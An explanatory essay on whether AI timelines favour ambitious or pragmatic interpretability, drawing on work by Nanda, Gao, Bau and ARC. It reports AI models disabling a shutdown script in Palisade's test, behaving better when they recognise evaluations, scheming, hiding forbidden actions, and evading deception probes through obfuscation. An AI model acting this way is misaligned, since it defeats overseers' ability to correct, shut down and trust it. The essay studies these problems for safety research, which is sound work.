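# How AI timelines bear on the choice between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

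## What ambitious and pragmatic interpretability are, and why time matters to the choice

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI models. Nobody writes the rules a language model uses to answer a question. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the answers are good, but doesn't explain what each number does. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a network's behavior by its internal parts and the computations they perform. Its ambitious form tries to understand fully, or almost fully, how a network computes its outputs. Its pragmatic form starts from a safety problem, uses the simplest method that helps, and judges the work by results on tasks. How to divide effort between them depends partly on when developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

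A researcher with three years of funding could try to explain every part of one small network, far weaker than any commercial product, and learn how to do the same for larger ones. Or the researcher could build monitors that look for signs of deception in the internal state of a model that millions of people already use. If dangerous systems are twenty years away, studying the small network looks like a good use of the money, and the monitors may well be obsolete before anyone badly needs them. If such systems are four years away, the monitors could be running when they arrive, while the methods for explaining networks may still work only on small ones. The researcher has to choose without knowing how far away dangerous systems are.

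### What researchers look at, and with what tools

A network processes text or images in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into the next. These numbers are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. If someone types "Paris" and then "Lyon" into a chatbot, only the activations change. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is a single number.

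A feature is a property of the input that the activations represent, such as the text being in French. It may correspond to one neuron or a combination of several. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes a deliberately simple model with 512 neurons, in which one combination stood for "God".

Features act on one another, and a circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the model's answer.

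A network would be easy to read if each neuron had one job, but early studies of an image model found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation became superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons stores the features as overlapping combinations of neurons, so that a single neuron takes part in several unrelated ones. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who worked on the early studies, now disputes that explanation and thinks the field misread the evidence. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation, taken separately) in one open language model have one main job. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found a less encouraging trend. Larger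 models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, or piece of text, but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. The outcome of this dispute matters for timing because superposition is a large part of why full understanding has looked so distant.

Researchers built the sparse autoencoder (SAE) to undo superposition. It is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations *x* as a sum, *x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …. Each *d* is a fixed direction for one candidate feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature on a given input. Nearly all the *f*'s are zero for any given input. For the neuron above, a good SAE would return one feature for cat faces and another for car fronts. The sum never matches *x* exactly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) point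 out that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones left in the error, so the error is more than noise.

Probes take less work. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one concept. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and classifies the concept as present if the sum passes a threshold. To make a dog probe for a vision model, researchers collect pictures with and without dogs and fit the weights that best distinguish them. Chris Olah, a founder of the field who works at Anthropic, used this example as a caution in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). In the layer just before the one that contains a dog-head detector, the network already has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe trained on that earlier layer will combine these into an accurate "dog detector", even though the layer may have no dog-head feature. The probe still works for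 telling whether a picture contains a dog, but it can mislead someone who wants to know how the network works.

A steering vector changes a model, whereas a probe only measures it. Researchers add a direction *v* to the model's activations, or subtract it, and observe how the output changes. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, in a project supervised by Nanda and colleagues, used an SAE to find features that were active for people and things the model had facts about. By steering with these features, they could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to a simple question.

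### Two aims, and where they overlap

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao describes the ambitious goal as fully understanding how neural networks work. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, admits that full understanding has no watertight definition and proposes to measure progress by testing explanations. In one kind of test, researchers describe when a feature should be active, replace the real activations with those the description predicts, and check whether the model still performs as well. In another, they isolate a circuit, disable everything outside it, and check whether the behavior survives. Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao knows of, so researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time. An intermediate target is an "interpretable GPT-1", a readable counterpart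 to OpenAI's first GPT model of 2018, which would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that the goal is coherent. No person can keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and if the aim shrinks to answering particular questions more reliably, the commenter saw little reason to keep calling it ambitious. The objection is partly fair, and it is a reason to say "nearly full" and to treat the boundary as a matter of degree. Plenty of work is still clearly ambitious. The Alignment Research Center, for instance, looks for mechanistic explanations of network behavior that it can use to detect and correct misalignment. Its executive director calls this program "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

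Pragmatic researchers work backward from a problem. Nanda and colleagues, who make up Google DeepMind's interpretability team, first ask what would help AGI go well, then look for a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a problem expected in future ones. One example involves evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. A very capable future model might behave well only when tested, so the proxy task is to suppress such behavior in a current model that shows it. Researchers then try prompts, probes, steering vectors and simply reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before its answer), and use more complex methods only when these fail. Much of this work doesn't involve explaining mechanisms, and the team acknowledges that its program is broader than mechanistic interpretability.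 The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the approach has 30 to 60 full-time staff.

Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability have different goals and different standards of success. A steering vector that works for reasons nobody can explain is a good pragmatic result but a poor ambitious one. A complete account of a tiny network is a good ambitious result, but it has little pragmatic value, at least until somebody finds a use for it.

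The two approaches also differ in payoff horizon, the time between doing research and its becoming useful for safety. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly value work that is useful within two to five. Researchers in ambitious interpretability seldom say when they expect their work to be useful. One supporter, commenting on Gao's post, suggested that a "promising" agenda should mean one that could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labor as well.

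Some projects serve both aims. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined a basic question, what single neurons contribute to a model's output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested practical uses of such neurons. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labeled examples. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods. The field's definition of understanding also covers both aims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review with contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms either to predict its behavior,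 even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals.

### Four kinds of time

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated level, such as AGI. People often shorten it to a single year, which leaves out information that planners need. Two forecasters could both name 2036 as the year by which AGI is as likely as not, while one gives it a 30% chance of arriving before 2030 and the other gives it 5%. A project that delivers at the end of 2029 would be six times as likely to come too late on the first forecast as on the second. The stated level matters too, since AI could become dangerous before it reaches AGI or some time after. Nanda and colleagues use "short timelines" to mean two to five years, and they give that range a substantial probability without predicting it.

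How long a research program takes is separate from AI timelines. It depends on how hard the problem is, how many people work on it and how well their methods scale, and a program can produce some useful results before it ends. AI progress also affects its length somewhat. Olah thought in 2023 that the best way for interpretability to keep pace with AI might be to let AI do much of the work, though that raises the question of whether to trust the model doing it.

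Once finished, a tool is useful for a limited time. A monitor that reads the chain of thought is available now, but it loses its value if later models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sees signs of this in one of the company's newest models, which is much better than its predecessors at solving problems silently (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). An explanation of why a method works may stay useful for longer if future networks resemble present ones in the relevant way.

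The last of these times is feedback time, which is how long a researcher waits to learn whether the work is succeeding. It can be short even when the others are long. A team may need many years to understand a large model but find out within a week whether its latest circuit passes a test.

People conflate these quantities in many disputes. Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind aim to learn within two weeks whether a new direction shows promise. They say such quick feedback would matter even if AGI were twenty years away, so showing that AGI is far off would weaken only part of their case. Gao's claim that many pragmatic methods will certainly break at some point is about useful life. It counts against a given tool only if the tool breaks before it has done its job, and that depends on the timeline.

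A critic replying to Nanda and colleagues objected to the ten-year limit by asking readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would work within ten years. The critic argued that the greatest discoveries almost never come with a known use. This is a strong objection to impatience in science, but a much weaker one against someone who wants results in ten years because the danger may arrive by then. Its strength depends on the reason for the limit, which could be a forecast or a view about how research makes progress.

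### From a long-term program to an open debate

In 2023 the ambitious program had no deadline. Olah hoped that researchers would first solve superposition and then list all of a model's features, and that the complete list might one day support claims as strong as "a model will never lie". He called the idea speculative, thought it had a significant chance of failing, and expected researchers to achieve more by following their own taste than by explicitly planning backward from safety goals. Money and enthusiasm followed, but by 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, the early clarity had given way to confusion. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had already given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models when he spoke to podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025. The team announced its change of approach on December 1, 2025, and Gao's defense of the ambitious goal appeared four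 days later.

That exchange produced several positions. Google DeepMind's team favors work tested on today's models, because short timelines are a real possibility and feedback is valuable. Gao holds that safety methods must be based on understanding if they are to keep working on systems unlike today's. Anthropic's team, which for years made full understanding its main goal, now favors research that it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some defenders of the ambitious program think it could still succeed in time, because timelines may be longer than a few years and AI may take over much of the labor. Others mainly want different laboratories to keep making different bets. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published in the same month as the first two posts, argues that both camps are right about something important and that both miss something.

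## The argument that short timelines favor tools for today's models

Google DeepMind's team makes the fullest case for the pragmatic side in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Its members had pursued the ambitious program and spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before deciding that the technique didn't justify so much of the field's effort. Short timelines are one of several reasons they give for changing course, and their case depends less on the date of AGI than it first appears to.

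### The premises and the conclusion

Nanda and colleagues don't set their argument out in numbered form. A strong version of it goes like this:

1. The main aim of the work is to make AGI go well.
2. AGI could arrive within two to five years. This needn't be the likeliest outcome, only likely enough to plan for.
3. Those early-arrival cases are the most important ones to influence, and research can influence them only if it becomes useful before AGI arrives.
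4. Researchers are unlikely to reach near-complete understanding of the most capable models in that time.
5. Partial understanding, and sometimes simple methods that involve hardly any, already help with real safety problems.
6. Whatever the date of AGI, researchers make faster progress per unit of effort when objective tests show them whether they are getting anywhere.
7. Too few interpretability researchers currently work this way.

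The conclusion is that one more interpretability researcher who shares the aim will probably do more good by working on safety-relevant tasks with today's models than by trying to reverse-engineer a network completely.

Most of this argument stays close to the original text, but the claim that full understanding will come too late is stronger than what Nanda and colleagues write. They say that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, but that they can't rule out success with enough time and investment. The argument needs the stronger claim because if researchers could fully understand a leading model within three years, short timelines would be no reason to stop trying.

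The team says little about dates beyond the ten-year limit and the window of two to five years. They favor the shorter window because they think the cases where dangerous systems arrive early are the most important to influence. In a footnote, they add that these cases are also among the easiest to prepare for through experiments, since today's systems will be better stand-ins for the dangerous ones. They write that either the point about short timelines or the point about feedback is enough to motivate "some of our high-level approach". They accept that readers confident in very long timelines won't fully share their urgency.

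Counted from December 2025, the shorter window ends between the end of 2027 and the end of 2030, and the ten-year limit falls at the end of 2035. The team doesn't derive the ten-year figure from a forecast. An ambitious eight-year project to understand a mid-sized model would finish within the ten-year limit but after the shorter window had ended.

Refuting the premise about timelines would not refute the premise about feedback, or vice versa. If somebody showed that AGI can't arrive before 2045, the reason to prefer work that is useful by 2030 would disappear, but a researcher could still waste years on an idea that a simple test would have ruled out in a month. And a serious chance of AGI in three years would be a reason to build a monitor that works next year, even if a study of past research found that quick feedback makes no difference to the rate of discovery.

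Neither premise alone establishes the conclusion. Ambitious researchers can get quick feedback too, for instance from Gao's tests of circuits. The team's case for pragmatic work also needs a claim they admit is more controversial, that people should judge ambitious reverse-engineering by what it achieves on tasks rather than by how closely its explanations reproduce a model's activations. Someone can agree that feedback is valuable but reject that standard, on the grounds that an explanation may be correct for years before anyone finds a use for it.

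A different gap in the timeline premise is that it treats the date of AGI as fixed. One reader of the post thought that if timelines are too short to do the real work, people should try to lengthen them. This reader would have additional interpretability researchers work on policy and activism first and prepare for early AGI second. The Google DeepMind team partly answers this in a companion piece published the same day, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* It points out that rigorous evidence about why a model misbehaved would also be valuable to people who want to pause or slow AI, because it would help others react properly to a warning. That makes some pragmatic work useful under either strategy, though it doesn't show that research is a better use of a person's time than politics.

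### From a target problem to a two-week check

The method has four steps, and timelines affect some of them much more than others.

A researcher first picks a target problem, which the Google DeepMind team calls a North Star. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the choice as a series of filters. He starts with everything that might help AGI go well, then narrows it to what is on the critical path, what interpretability researchers are especially good at, and finally what they can study on today's models. In the companion piece, the team names several targets that pass these filters. Researchers could work out whether a model that planted a security flaw was scheming or merely confused. They could fix weak points in other safety methods, such as tests that a model recognizes as tests. Or they could build probes that use so little compute that they can check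 for sabotage every time a model runs.

None of these targets requires a complete explanation of a model. The team looks for such problems because it considers interpretability good at qualitative insight but weak at precision. For example, investigators can show that a model was scheming on one occasion if they have enough evidence about that occasion, but to show that it would never scheme, they would have to rule out every way it might.

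Timelines matter most at this first step. The team looks for problems that lie between the present and AGI, and a later AGI would allow targets that take longer to reach. It also recommends some work with no clear link to AGI, such as safety tools that people outside interpretability use on current models. The team sees this work as a hedge against being wrong about the future, because a group that keeps making current models safer will have done something valuable whenever AGI arrives.

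Researchers then choose a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they had moved closer to the target. In one example that Nanda and colleagues like, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the investigators had access to a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents. Some of the successful solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated search, and they are unsure whether those would work on a real case. Researchers can also optimize too hard for a proxy. A lie detector that catches only open admissions such as "I should lie now" would do very well on a benchmark full of them but miss strategic deception.

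The date of AGI affects this step indirectly, because a proxy is more useful if future models resemble present ones. The team expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's models if AGI comes soon. If AGI is twenty years away, the same task would probably be a poorer guide, though testing ideas against something objective would be just as useful. One commenter doubted that today's natural problems are the best proxies even for the near future, since later models will understand their situation better and may resist investigation. Researchers can now extract secrets by forcing a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is", but that may work only because current models don't guard against it. The commenter preferred to build models with the expected traits and test methods on those. The discussion ended close to agreement that specially built models are better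 for testing one narrow trait and real models are better for open exploration.

Researchers then try the simplest method that could work. The team's own example began with a test by Palisade Research, in which a model solves easy math problems and learns that it will soon be shut down. It can disable the shutdown script, and sometimes does so even after the instruction "please let us shut you down". In a July 2025 interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, Nanda said that this had worried him. His colleague Senthooran Rajamanoharan started by reading the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time. The model reasoned that it couldn't finish its problems once it was off, or that the odd script might be the real puzzle. Rajamanoharan then changed the prompt to state that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. Gemini complied every time, and the team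 ended the project without examining the model's activations.

The changed prompt makes confusion a well-supported explanation for Gemini's behavior. That explanation is less certain for other systems, because Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialize in coding, still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. The team couldn't examine those models' internals.

This preference for simple methods hardly depends on timelines, since nobody gains by trying the more laborious method first. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh identifies a drawback of this preference. Researchers who work with a model's internals do extra work, then compete with methods that only need its outputs. The projects that survive are those that outperform these methods, whether or not they produced any understanding. The shutdown study fits this description, since it explained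 Gemini's behavior but revealed nothing about the computation that produced it. How much that matters depends on whether anyone will later need the missing understanding and whether there will still be time to get it.

The last step is a two-week deadline for finding a proxy task, meant for projects that start from curiosity. Researchers set the period in advance and preferably review the results with someone outside the project. If they have no proxy task by then, they may extend the period once. Other projects start from a proxy task and keep it throughout. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, for example, set out to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the examples. After several ideas failed, they found that they could remove the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training.

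Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin worked in this second way. They compared a model before and after it was trained to reason at length, and noticed that the largest differences came at the start of certain sentences, such as those that begin with "Wait" and reconsider an earlier step. The original model could already backtrack, but didn't do it at the right points. They then confirmed this idea with a proxy task, in which the original model wrote the text while the trained one determined when to backtrack. The pair recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance.

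The two-week deadline is a practical choice and has little to do with the date of AGI. Nanda and colleagues allow more time where experiments are slow, as in the design of new network architectures. They also describe a successful exception, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. In one project, the group spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to a chatbot's usual persona. Nanda and colleagues think the project might have failed if it had adopted a proxy task early. They attribute the group's success to research taste and early access to new models, which they expect many of their readers lack. The deadline is a safeguard for people who might otherwise spend months on unproductive work.

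### Reasons that don't depend on a date

Nanda's change of mind had little to do with forecasts. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". Early in his career he worked under Olah at Anthropic, and in one project he studied the weights of a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network had developed its own method, using Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities. That result helped persuade him that researchers might be able to understand everything important in a model. He always thought this would probably fail, but that the possible reward justified trying.

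By July 2025 Nanda thought it had been right to try ambitious interpretability, but that it hadn't worked out very well. Asked why, he gave technical reasons. A model naming Michael Jordan's sport looks up the fact, but it also leans toward "basketball" because the word "Jordan" appears and because basketball is a common sport. A full explanation would have to include all of these small influences. Nanda compared this to knowing that a man is speaking 1% faster than usual because of how he slept. He no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, and he didn't expect any other method to do so either. He summarized the change in his view as going from a low chance that the field would be an incredibly big deal to a high chance that it would be a medium one.

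In the same interview, Nanda sorted the field by risk and reward. Applied work on current problems, such as monitoring for misuse, has low risk and low reward, while ambitious reverse-engineering has high risk and high reward. Model biology, his term for studying why a model behaves as it does, falls in between. Short timelines would make ambitious reverse-engineering less attractive, because a long program that finishes after AGI arrives would be too late to improve safety. But Nanda's reasons for moving toward the middle would hold on any timeline.

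Experience with research that lacked a clear test also influenced the team. Nanda said in his talk that he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve sparse autoencoders' scores on reconstructing activations. The work became more productive once the team asked what sparse autoencoders could do.

AI models changed as well. Before 2025, evaluation awareness was mostly a theoretical concern, and researchers had seen little more than an occasional remark from a model that it seemed to be in a test. By the end of 2025, Anthropic could study it in a model it was about to release and partly suppress it with a steering vector. Nanda said nobody could have done this work a year earlier. Researchers had also become better at deliberately training a model to behave badly, which gives them a known answer to check their methods against.

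The newer models give pragmatic researchers better problems to study, but they are also harder to explain completely. In the companion piece, the Google DeepMind team estimates that a model with about 50 layers can carry out around 100 steps in sequence while producing one token, and around 100,000 over a 1,000-token chain of thought. Most tools for tracing circuits cover how a model produces a single token, and it isn't obvious which of the thousand a researcher should trace. The team thinks this problem is solvable.

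Nanda and colleagues now think the strongest argument for the new approach is that it seems useful. In their closing appeal, they again mention AGI timelines, which they call "plausibly relatively short", but they also cite the state of current models. If they expected longer timelines, they would therefore probably change which problems they work on but not return to complete reverse-engineering.

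Evidence that full understanding is easier than it looked would be a more direct challenge. Cammarata offered some in October 2026, claiming that most neurons in large language models are readable after all. Nanda publicly disputed this, and according to the International Business Times' coverage of Cammarata's essay, he thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. If Cammarata is right, the years of disappointing results may be due more to the wrong tools than to the difficulty of the problem, and the team would need to raise its low expectations for ambitious work.

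### Breakthroughs, quick wins and the next researcher

Many scientists would object that this approach gives up breakthroughs for quick wins. A few discoveries account for much of the value of basic science, and nobody can pick them out in advance. A rule that ends unpromising projects after two weeks may end one that would have led to such a discovery. Nanda and colleagues reply that this "might be true" and that their team disagrees about how much weight to give it.

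David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, illustrates the objection with the history of Venetian glass (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025). In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano sold spectacles, which Bau considers pragmatic work of enormous value. When the Dutch spyglass appeared, Galileo raised its magnification from threefold to twentyfold and showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the instrument at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to see, and found the moons of Jupiter.

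A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long wrestled with the major scientific questions of his day. Bau agreed and revised the text. The corrected story fits the team's advice on exploration better than it supports research without feedback. Galileo had a question in mind and could soon see whether the telescope helped to answer it. He also had no deadline. If he had needed the answer to prevent a disaster in 1612, the Senate could reasonably have asked him to keep watching for ships.

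The deeper disagreement is about aims, and no forecast of AGI would settle it. Bau ranks detecting deception below research that helps people learn from AI, and also wants to know what thinking is, even if the answer has no practical use. Nanda and colleagues accept that target problems are less relevant to someone with that kind of goal, but they would still want objective tests.

People also disagree about whether partial measures work at all. The commenter who invoked Newton and Darwin against the ten-year limit also thought that constant reasoning about impact steers people away from important science. They later explained that an engineering approach to safety might succeed, but only through luck, and could also do harm. A defender of the team's approach answered that nearly all progress comes in small steps, and that on balance such work reduces the risk substantially. The timeline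 argument depends on the defender being right, because having partial measures ready by 2029 in case AGI arrives early helps only if they lower the risk.

The team's main answer to the charge of chasing quick wins is that they are advising the next researcher, and that ambitious work should remain "one bet among several". Suppose 150 people pursue ambitious work and 50 pursue pragmatic work. Even if the ambitious program is more valuable, the 151st person might add little to it, while the 51st pragmatic researcher takes on a problem that nobody else is studying. This answers the fear that the team wants to end the ambitious program, but not the objection that the program already has too few people.

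The numbers behind the claim are weak. Nanda and colleagues believe that curiosity-driven science attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it, but they say it's hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. In July 2025 Nanda estimated that the whole field had a couple of hundred people, several times the Shallow Review's later estimate for the pragmatic approach. If both figures are roughly right, pragmatic researchers were a minority, but many of the others were doing basic science that didn't aim at full understanding either.

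Advice about where one more researcher should work also goes out of date as people follow it. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has since made a similar shift, which weakens the case for moving another person in the same direction unless the number of urgent problems has grown just as fast. It may have, since Lindsey's reasons for the change include cyberattacks that AI models carried out on real people and systems, and attempts by models to cover up actions their developers had forbidden.

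## The argument that understanding must come first

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao's defense of the ambitious goal, focuses on what people will need to know when AGI arrives and barely discusses when that will be. The strongest form of the argument is that safety methods nobody understands may fail without warning on systems unlike today's, so developers need to know how those systems work before they can rely on the methods. Gao thinks, more modestly, that a method is more likely to keep working the better people understand why it works.

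### Two reasons to want full understanding

Gao compares two ways of finding a bug in software. A programmer can add print statements, which display a value at a chosen point in the program, and run the program many times. Each run gives only a few bits of information, and the picture that emerges is often confusing or wrong. A debugger, which can pause the program and show what it is doing, tends to expose many false assumptions at once, including some the programmer didn't know they were making. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would do the same for AI, especially when a model's behavior fits several explanations, as it does when the model may be scheming.

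More testing may not help in such a case. If a model always writes secure code in tests, it may do so everywhere or only when it detects signs of a test. If it recognizes every test, both explanations predict secure code equally well, so by Bayes' rule even a thousand clean results would not change their relative odds. Evidence about what inside the model produced the code could still change them.

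*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar case with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's existing tests found misaligned behavior at a rate of 0%, but the rate rose to about 8% when Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness. The tests alone had missed the problem, as Gao would expect, but the team could reveal it with a single direction in the activations, without anything like a full account of the model. The case is better evidence for looking inside models than for trying to understand everything in them. Still, the vector was only a partial solution, so it couldn't show how much misbehavior remained hidden.

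Gao's other reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to software that someone fixed by changing vaguely relevant settings until it ran again. The fix may last for years or fail at the next update, and the person who made it can't tell which. Someone who knows why a method works can judge which changes to a model would break it, or is at least more likely to get some warning before it fails. Gao also hopes that rigorous study of small models will reveal recurring patterns that make larger models easier to explain.

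Google DeepMind's team concedes that foundational science might be the more robust choice if AGI turns out to be wildly different from today's language models. But it adds that it's hard to tell what will carry over, and that much existing mechanistic interpretability doesn't carry over well either. That's a fair reply, because a complete description of one network may be as specific to that network as any probe. Gao's reason supports research on questions that many networks share. The team's example is superposition, which has stayed relevant for years and across architectures.

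### Feedback from stricter tests

Gao agrees with the pragmatic side that a field needs good feedback, but argues that his tests of features and circuits already provide it for ambitious work. Every current method fails the strictest of these tests, so they leave plenty of room to measure improvement. He points out that AI capabilities research has advanced very quickly even though AGI, like the goal of ambitious interpretability, is hard to define.

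Gao thinks the obstacle is social. A researcher who adopts a stricter test may work hard and end up with a circuit that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, and few people want to write that paper. He therefore wants the field to give far more credit for rigor. His own group has already made some measurable progress, finding much smaller circuits than earlier researchers did for behaviors of similar complexity.

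This is a good answer to the claim that ambitious researchers can't tell whether they are making progress. The Google DeepMind team's bad experience with sparse autoencoders involved reconstruction scores, which are a weaker test than Gao's. A wrong explanation of a circuit should fail Gao's tests. But those tests can't show whether a correct explanation helps anyone make a model safer. Researchers could pass stricter tests every year until AGI arrives and still have nothing a developer could use.

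### Where dates enter the argument

Gao doesn't forecast when AGI will arrive or give a date by which ambitious work should succeed, though he expects a lot more progress in the next few years. His claims about the value of understanding don't depend on timelines, since a debugger is more informative than print statements regardless of when AGI arrives. But his case for doing the work now does, because building the debugger makes sense only if it has a reasonable chance of being ready while it can still affect the outcome.

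The point about unfamiliar systems also depends on timing. Google DeepMind's team expects an early AGI to resemble today's models. If it does, knowledge that outlasts those models is least needed when AGI arrives soon, which is the scenario the team most wants to prepare for. An early AGI could still differ from today's models if designs change rapidly, particularly if AI does much of the designing.

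A commenter under Gao's post supplied the missing step about time. Many safety methods find a signal of bad behavior and then optimize against it. Suppose developers build a probe for deception and penalize a model during training whenever the probe detects any. Training then rewards the model both for deceiving less and for deceiving in ways the probe misses, which researchers call obfuscation. Obfuscation happens more slowly if developers use the probe only to choose between training recipes, but some pressure toward it remains. The commenter therefore thinks there may be a limit to how useful all such methods can be.

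Ambitious interpretability should be able to achieve much more than pragmatic interpretability if it works in time. Developers who understand what went wrong could correct the cause instead of penalizing the symptom. Signals based on full understanding may also be harder to evade, even under the same pressure. Another commenter thought this understated the problem with pragmatic methods, because in the worst case an AI could encrypt its thoughts and comply with every test until it was too late.

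The first commenter gives three reasons to think success in time is still plausible: some existing research programs look reasonably promising, timelines may well be longer than a few years, and AI may be able to do much of the work. In that last case, research done now could help people prepare to hand that work to AI.

This argument is better than Gao's for someone deciding what to work on, because it includes a condition about time. It's also modest, since the commenter thinks pragmatic interpretability is great and only wants the field not to abandon ambitious work entirely. The commenter guesses that people who disagree mostly doubt the existing research programs. That fits how Neel Nanda explained changing his own mind, since he gave technical reasons rather than a forecast.

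The greater potential value of ambitious work also has to make up for the risk of finishing late. Suppose a pragmatic project is sure to be ready in time, and a successful ambitious one would be worth five times as much. The ambitious project is the better choice only if its chance of succeeding in time is above one in five. The commenter doesn't estimate the relative value or the chance of success, and presents the resistance to obfuscation only as a possibility.

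### Science, engineering and luck

The critic who cited Newton and Darwin against Google DeepMind's ten-year limit wants safety research to include more science, meaning work that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that, if it succeeds, lets people know in advance that it will work. In the critic's view, some safety research mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders, and much of the rest is engineering, which tries to make models better aligned without explaining intelligence.

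The critic sees ambitious interpretability as an attempt at science in this sense. Pragmatic interpretability is meant to be engineering, but the critic worries that it will drift toward persuasion. For example, a project to stop models from acting differently in tests could become part of a method for correcting them or material for a briefing.

The critic worries about doing harm, and argues that people have to attempt something principled for their work to be reliably beneficial. This doesn't mean the critic believes everyone will die unless researchers understand intelligence from first principles. But the critic finds it unclear whether safety testing, or almost any work on AI governance, does more good than harm. The only parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to the critic are mechanistic interpretability and agent foundations, the theoretical study of systems that pursue goals.

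The defender who credited nearly all progress to small steps, which the critic called engineering, counted a large amount of ordinary academic research as engineering. That makes the claim easier to accept. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, for instance, could prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps no one would know beforehand that it would. The defender granted that almost any part of AI safety, including the scientific part, has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but still expected a substantial benefit overall.

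The disagreement about knowing in advance whether a method works is the one most relevant to timelines. If developers get only one chance with a dangerous system, a method they can verify beforehand is worth far more than one that turns out to work but couldn't be verified. That extra value disappears if a company releases the system before the method is ready. The critic's position is therefore more persuasive to someone who expects long timelines or thinks governments can make companies wait.

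Another participant in the discussion pointed out that curiosity had also driven most of the AI progress that created the danger. The critic answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand cognition, and that when deep learning rose, researchers paused this aim in favor of scores easier to measure. The critic admitted that it's easy to fit such a theory to events afterward.

A simpler reason to be careful about dismissing a line of research is that unfashionable areas can become central. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* notes that language generation was once a niche topic and now practically defines AI. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, was deeply unfashionable until it became the hottest topic seemingly overnight in 2022. The paper gives this history as a reason to be wary of steering people away from whole areas. That's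 a good reason for some people to continue with ambitious work, but we can't tell from these examples which unfashionable area will succeed next, or whether it will do so before AGI.

### Failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants understanding for a narrower purpose. It hopes to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically, even if nobody has seen it fail.

Testers usually estimate a failure rate by sampling *n* inputs and counting the failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. For a model that fails once in a billion uses, a million tests have about a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. If it were used a billion times a day, it would still fail about once a day. After *n* tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.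 Even this bound assumes the model behaves in use as it does in testing, which is false for a model that recognizes tests.

Developers can also search for inputs that cause bad behavior and train the model on those they find. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this the standard way to improve a model's worst-case behavior. They propose estimating the total probability of all such inputs, which developers could then try to reduce even when a search finds no examples.

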